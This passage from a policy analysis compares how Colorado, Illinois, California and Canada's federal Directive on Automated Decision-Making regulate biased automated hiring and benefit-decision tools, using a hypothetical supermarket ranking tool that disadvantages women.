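| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | To the extent commercially reasonable |
| Provider's documents | Bias testing, data, limitations, instructions | Data categories, known limitations and risks, instructions |
| Contracts that shift liability | No rule | Void where they cover a firm's own discrimination |

The right to correct data would not fix the bias in the ranking tool. A rejected woman can ask the supermarket to correct a wrong date in her employment history, but the bias is in the review scores of past employees, which are not her data, and in her predicted score, which the law expressly excludes from correction.

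Human review could help her more. The new law defines meaningful review more strictly than the old one did. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to overrule the tool, consider the primary evidence and not default to the tool's output. A reviewer who read her application carefully might see that she was as good a candidate as many of the men interviewed. But the tool has rejected 900 people, and the supermarket could argue that reviewing them all is not commercially reasonable. If only a few people ask for review, it may reverse a few rejections and leave the tool unchanged.

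The provider and the supermarket must keep records for three years, but only those needed to show that they complied with the new law. A file of notices and request forms would probably be enough. Neither firm has to record how many women and men the tool selected.

A violation counts as a deceptive trade practice, and again only the attorney general can enforce the duties. Until 2030, he must first give a firm 60 days to cure the violation if he thinks a cure is possible, unless the firm violated the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature provided $46,190 for the first budget year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee. New York's department received no new resources for its audit law, but it had a narrower job, since Colorado's law covers lending, housing and education as well as employment.

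### Did the rejected women lose any protection?

The women can still challenge an unjustified gap under Title VII, and neither version of the Colorado law removed any state or federal claim. The new law also provides that complying with it is no defence under any other law. Supporters of the repeal can therefore argue that Colorado removed paperwork and left the prohibition on discrimination in place.

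The new law also makes software vendors' liability more explicit. A provider or deployer "may be held liable" under state anti-discrimination law for a decision that the technology materially influenced, and the court must divide fault between them. The provider is liable only if the deployer used the tool as intended or advertised. These provisions seem to address the question in *Mobley v. Workday*, whether a vendor can be liable for rejections by its customers, but the law also states that it creates no new private right to sue. Courts may therefore have to decide whether it extends vendors' liability or only confirms what already existed.

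The new law is clearer about contracts. A provider might require every customer to pay any damages the provider owes over the ranking tool. Large providers can often insist on such terms, which leave them little reason to fix the tool. The new law voids these terms so far as they cover the provider's own discriminatory acts. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) advises companies to review their vendor contracts immediately. Providers can still buy insurance to spread the cost.

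Colorado repealed the duty to look for discrimination. Under the 2024 law, the supermarket would have had to analyse the risk every year and keep the analysis, which the attorney general could have demanded without waiting for a complaint. If the file showed 70 men and 30 women, public and private cases would both have been much easier to bring. The applicants suing Workday lack this kind of evidence.

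How much the women lost depends on how honestly firms would have done the assessments. The supermarket could have pooled data, measured only what was convenient or concluded that the gap was justified. The duty also covered only what was reasonably known or available to the deployer, which might have excluded the sex of applicants who did not state it. New York's experience suggests that some firms would have decided the law did not cover them. However, Colorado's definition was broader, and its attorney general could have asked firms for a file they were supposed to have, whereas New York's department usually could not tell whether an audit was due. The loss was probably real but smaller than the phrase "duty of care" implies, because the presumption would have protected most firms that completed the steps.

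### The attorney general's draft rules

The details of the new rights depend on rules that the attorney general must adopt by 1 January 2027. His office published a draft in August 2026, revised it in October and held a hearing on 26 October (Colorado Attorney General, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*).

The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), requires more than the statute's wording does. A rejection notice must give the principal reasons, and citing the employer's internal standards is too vague. If the reason was a score, the notice must disclose the score and the personal data behind it. If it was an inference, such as income guessed from an address, the notice must identify the inference. A deployer that cannot accurately explain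 why the software influenced a rejection does not comply.

That last rule could constrain the product itself. A supermarket could not lawfully reject people with a model so opaque that nobody can explain its decisions, so it would have to buy a different one or leave the decision to people. The rule would not exclude a biased model whose decisions can be clearly explained. The supermarket might truthfully tell a woman that the ranking tool scored her 58 because of a career break and short periods in earlier jobs. It could send 900 accurate notices without any recipient learning that women scored lower as a group. The draft allows but does not require deployers to add statistics about everyone's results, and it does not mention statistics by sex.

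The new law defines when software materially influences a decision, but lets regulators clarify how the definition applies. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* reported that regulators had asked the public to choose between two tests. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Jordan Crenshaw (2026) of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, writes that the test they chose for the October draft presumes influence whenever a decision-maker saw the software's output about a person and the final decision was consistent with it. The employer can rebut this presumption, for instance with records showing that the reviewer independently considered substantial information.

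Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation, because a careful recruiter who happens to agree with the software falls under the presumption. That is true, but only the employer has records of how the recruiter worked. The presumption also addresses the weakness that produced null compliance in New York. A recruiter who opens only the top 100 applications has not independently agreed with the software's rejection of the other 900.

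The Chamber also opposes a rule that employers must name each source of personal data, and wants at least a year to comply after the final rules appear. The Department of Law offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported similar requests from banks and technology groups. Consumer groups want stricter rules. EPIC, a privacy advocacy organisation, called the draft a positive step, but its lawyer Kara Williams told the October hearing that many of the rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility for harm.

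### Illinois and California regulate the effect

Two other states have covered AI under ordinary employment discrimination law without creating a high-risk category. Since 1 January 2026, an Illinois amendment, HB 3773, has made it a civil rights violation for an employer to use AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group in recruitment, hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal. The amendment also bans using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups and requires employers to tell people that they use AI for these purposes.

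Illinois requires no impact assessment, risk programme or audit, so the supermarket cannot defend itself by showing that it completed one. A rejected woman has to discover the gap herself. She can file a charge with the state's Department of Human Rights and may later go to court. The amendment does not set a permitted gap or mention the employer's usual defence that a practice is necessary for the job. Courts will have to decide whether that defence applies, and much of the law's strength depends on the answer.

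California's Civil Rights Council, which writes the state's employment discrimination rules, adopted a similar approach in regulations that took effect on 1 October 2025. An employer may not use an automated decision system that discriminates on a protected ground, subject to the usual defences. Under the rules, a firm that carries out functions such as screening applicants on an employer's behalf is the employer's agent, so a vendor may also be liable.

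California's rules do not require bias testing, but they make it relevant evidence. A court can consider whether the employer tested the tool, how good and how recent the testing was, what it found and how the employer responded. Colorado's 2024 law would have presumed that a firm had been careful if it completed the required steps. In California, a supermarket that tested the tool, found a ratio of 0.43 and kept using it would create evidence against itself. A court can also consider a failure to test. This weakens the incentive Reed and colleagues described to avoid looking for bias, though an employer may still gamble that nobody will sue.

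Employers in California must also keep the inputs and outputs of such systems for four years. Those records would not always include an applicant's age or sex, but an expert could do far more with them than with a Colorado file of notices.

There has been little time for enforcement. The 2024 Colorado law never applied, and its replacement does not apply until January. No ruling or settlement under the AI provisions in Illinois or California appears to be public yet. Discrimination charges often take years to resolve, and the people affected may not suspect that software played a part.

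California's privacy regulator has its own rules on automated decisions, which also start on 1 January 2027. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), they cover only larger businesses and data-heavy firms, and only software that makes a significant decision without real human involvement. These businesses must let people opt out or appeal to a human. A hiring tool is exempt if the business uses it solely to assess ability to do the job and it works for that purpose without unlawfully discriminating. Colorado's 2024 presumption treated completed procedures as evidence of care, whereas California lets a business avoid a procedure only if its tool works and does not discriminate.

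## Canada's scored impact assessment

A Canadian federal department answers a questionnaire about its software, and the answers add up to a score that determines which duties apply. Under Colorado's 2024 law, a tool was high-risk because of the kind of decision involved, and the assessment came afterwards. The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment does not produce a score.

The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that sets management rules for departments, issued the Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019 and required compliance from April 2020. The directive is an internal instruction, not a statute. It covers software that makes or helps to make decisions affecting a person's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as decisions about a visa, a benefit or a government job. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*,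 it applies to about 97 federal institutions but not to the tax agency, whose own statute exempts it. The directive does not bind private firms such as the supermarket, but a department that used the ranking tool to recruit staff would have to comply, because the guide lists résumé screening as a covered use.

### From answers to a level

The current questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. A system's share of those points puts it in one of four levels. The department completes the questionnaire when design begins and again before the system goes live, then publishes the final version.

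The duties in the table come from the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The requirements for peer review and human involvement still become stricter at higher impact levels.

| Level | Share of risk points | Notice and explanation | Peer review | Who may decide | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | General explanation of common results | None | Software alone | None |
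| II, moderate | 26–50% | Notice beforehand; reasons to anyone refused | At least one expert | Software alone | None |
| III, high | 51–75% | The same, plus a public description of the system | At least one expert | A human makes the final decision | Head of the department |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | As for Level III | At least two experts | A human makes the final decision | Treasury Board |

At every level, departments must also check their data, consult their lawyers, tell people how to challenge a decision, and set up processes to test for bias and monitor results.

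Suppose a department assesses the ranking tool. The maximum scores below are the questionnaire's own, and the tool's points are hypothetical.

| Area | Maximum | Ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 12 |
| System | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 9 |
| Type of decision | 8 | 1 |
| Impact on people | 52 | 28 |
| Data | 55 | 32 |
| Total | 169 | 90 |

The tool scored 53% of the points, which puts it in Level III. A human must therefore make the final decision, and the head of the department must approve the tool.

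### Can safeguards lower the level?

The questionnaire has another 41 questions about safeguards, worth up to 77 points. A department that earns at least 80% of them, which takes 62 points, may deduct 15% from its risk score. A department with fewer points gets no deduction. The deduction lowers the ranking tool's score from 90 to 76.5, or 45% of the maximum, which moves the tool down to Level II. At that level, the department no longer needs approval or a human to make the final decision.

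Paperwork can therefore change the label, but only for systems near a boundary. Those with roughly 86 to 99 risk points can drop from Level III to Level II, and those with roughly 129 to 149 can drop from Level IV to Level III. A system with the full 169 points would keep 85% of them after the deduction and stay in Level IV.

The deduction is defensible because good safeguards reduce risk and departments need some reason to adopt them. But departments earn many of the points for having a process, regardless of what it finds. In an earlier version of the questionnaire, a department earned two points for having a documented process for testing its data for bias, whether the test found nothing or an impact ratio of 0.43.

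A department may claim some safeguards in its first assessment before they exist. In the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), several questions begin "Will you" at the design stage and "Have you" before launch. The second assessment is supposed to identify promised safeguards that the department has not put in place.

The scoring instructions require a department that does not know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score. For a safeguard question, this is cautious, because the department gets no credit. For a risk question, it means that a department that has not found out about a danger scores lower than one that has. Reed and colleagues noticed that firms can benefit from not monitoring their AI, and this scoring rule creates the same kind of benefit for departments.

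### How one department scored itself

A published assessment of a system for unemployment benefits shows how much depends on the department's own judgement. Employment and Social Development Canada has to recalculate a claim when new information arrives, which happens about 300,000 times a year. The department trained a model to predict whether a recalculation would raise, lower or not change the benefit, so that it could close cases where nothing would change.

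Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, which uses the earlier version of the questionnaire, gives the system 30 risk points and places it in Level I. The system's 29 safeguard points did not reduce its score. Questions about data account for 18 of the 30 risk points, including four because the system connects to other IT systems. The department rated the effects on people's rights, dignity, health and finances as "little to no impact", which added one point each. It also answered that the stakes were not very high and that its clients were not particularly vulnerable, although many people who claim unemployment benefits have just lost their jobs. An official answered six questions, including why the effect on rights would be small, with the same paragraph about reducing the backlog.

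The department reported that the model correctly identifies claims with no change 90% of the time. If this means one in ten of the cases it closes should have led to a change, some claimants will not receive money they are owed. Staff planned to check a random sample by hand, and an officer recalculates a claim if the claimant asks about it. But a department does not have to give notice at Level I, so a claimant may have no reason to ask.

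The rating may still be right, since many of the errors could be small and an officer can correct them later. But the department that wanted to clear the backlog also decided how serious the errors were, and a Level I system requires no peer review.

### What a human final decision prevents

Most of the duties at the top levels are procedural. A department can notify applicants, explain its refusals and publish an expert's review, and still use a biased tool, because nothing obliges it to follow the expert's advice. The head of the department or the Treasury Board can refuse approval, but the directive sets no standard for when they should.

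The rule that a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV is the strongest constraint, because it limits what a department may build. An official must be responsible for any refusal of a benefit, and may notice an absurd result that the software would have let through.

The rule does not limit how many decisions may be wrong or require the official ever to disagree with the software. Managers who hire from the ranking tool's top 100 make every final hiring decision, but the women still don't get interviews.

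Some departments protect applicants more than their impact level requires by letting software approve applications but not refuse them. Canada's passport tool is rated "little to no impact", which would allow it to decide alone. But officers make every decision to refuse, cancel or revoke a passport, according to the Government of Canada's *How automation technology and facial recognition is used to process Canadian passports*. A software error is therefore less likely to deprive anyone of a passport, though people the tool does not approve may wait longer.

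*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) compared the official assessment of a visa triage system, which sorts applications by risk and so affects how officers handle them, with discussions among applicants on Reddit. Applicants described delay and uncertainty as harms in themselves, and the study found that the assessment did not adequately capture them. People who post on Reddit are not a random sample of applicants, and they can't tell whether software caused a particular delay, so the study is better evidence of what the assessment questionnaire leaves out than of what the triage system does.

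### Why Chinook has no published assessment

The immigration department has used a tool called Chinook since 2018 to summarise complex visa files so that officers can decide them faster. Immigration lawyers complained that officers relied on the summaries and sent out generic refusals that ignored the evidence. According to Das and colleagues, the department responded that Chinook is based on Microsoft Excel, is not AI and does not make decisions.

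Chinook would not fall outside the directive even if it used no AI and only produced summaries for officers. The official guide on scope says the directive is not limited to AI, and it lists generating a summary that officers use to judge eligibility as a covered use. Chinook's age is a better argument for excluding it. The directive applies to a system built or bought before April 2020 only if a department later modifies it significantly, and the department is the first to judge whether a change is significant.

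Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada had published seven assessments by late 2023, none of them for Chinook, according to its *CIMM* (2023). A department that considers its tool exempt has no assessment to publish, so outsiders face the same null compliance as in New York and cannot tell whether a missing assessment reflects an exemption or a violation.

In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), an applicant refused a work permit argued that the Chinook software had made the decision. The Federal Court upheld the refusal because the evidence showed that a visa officer had made it. On that reasoning, a court can uphold a decision signed by a human even if software shaped what that person saw. Applicants can still ask the court to overturn a refusal whose reasons ignore their evidence, whatever software the officer used.

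### Few assessments, many systems

Departments were slow to publish their assessments. An early report, Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, found only one completed assessment, by the Treasury Board. By August 2024 there were 22, nearly half of them from the immigration department, according to *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024) by the World Privacy Forum, a research group.

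In November 2025, the government published its first register of AI systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries. Twenty-two assessments would be about 5% of that number, but this is not a compliance rate, because the count of assessments is more than a year older than the register. The register also includes early research and pilot projects (Government of Canada, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025), while the directive covers only systems in use. About 86% of the registered systems serve internal purposes, and many of those probably have no part in decisions about individuals. However, an internal system can still fall under the directive, for example if it produces summaries that only officers see.

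A reader would need to know which of the 409 systems help to make decisions about people, and when departments built or modified them. Das and colleagues found that the register describes what the systems can do but mostly leaves out how officials use them, how much discretion officials keep and how they handle uncertain results. The researchers did not measure how consistently different people would classify the entries, but anyone can check whether an entry leaves out these details.

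The government compiled the register partly from the assessments, so it is not an independent check on them. The other sources were answers to parliamentary questions and other existing records, according to the OECD. In its *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* (2026), the Government of Canada promises that a second version, due by the end of 2026, will cover how departments trained their models and how they look for bias. That information would help outsiders more than a longer list of systems.

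The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, the staff report for a 2022–23 review, listed peer review and the timing of publication among the directive's challenges. The 2023 version of the directive requires departments to publish both the assessment and the peer review, or a summary of it, before a system goes live. The secretariat has since written a guide to make answers to the questionnaire better and more consistent.

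### What happens to a department that does not comply?

Under the 2023 text, the Treasury Board may respond to a breach with any measure it considers appropriate, within what the Financial Administration Act allows. The directive sets no fines and provides no compensation for people harmed by a breach. A refused applicant can use any appeal that exists for the decision itself, or go to court.

In 2023, a member of parliament asked whether the government had found any department or official in breach of the directive. The immigration department replied that nobody there had been found in breach, and that it had received a perfect score on the directive in its latest management review. It had also published more assessments than any other department. None of this shows whether its visa decisions were fair, because the directive sets no limit on errors or on gaps between groups.

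To get better evidence of compliance, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that a senior official approve each assessment and a summary of how the system is "fair, effective, transparent" and meets the directive's requirements. The department would send the summary to the secretariat before launch, and the secretariat would publish a yearly overview. The government adopted at least part of this plan, since the current guidance on the questionnaire mentions approving updated assessments and a second reporting duty. A named official now has more reason to read the file, but that official is normally responsible for the programme that will use the system.

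The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) went further on results. It proposed requiring departments to record complaints, unexpected effects and cases in which officials overruled the software, then use the findings to correct problems. The secretariat also proposed a list of unacceptable uses, such as inferring emotions to judge a person's skills. A ban on these uses would be a substantive limit that applied whatever a system's score, but the secretariat planned to put it in a separate directive on government services and technology.

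The 2025 questionnaire asks more directly about the kind of fault the ranking tool had. Departments must say whether they have checked for variables that stand in for protected characteristics, and whether they have compared the system's performance across groups. If they found a difference, they must also say whether it is "justified". A department that found an impact ratio of 0.43 would have to answer yes or no and describe what it had done about the gap. Publishing a false "yes" would be riskier than not mentioning the gap, but the department would still be judging its own tool.
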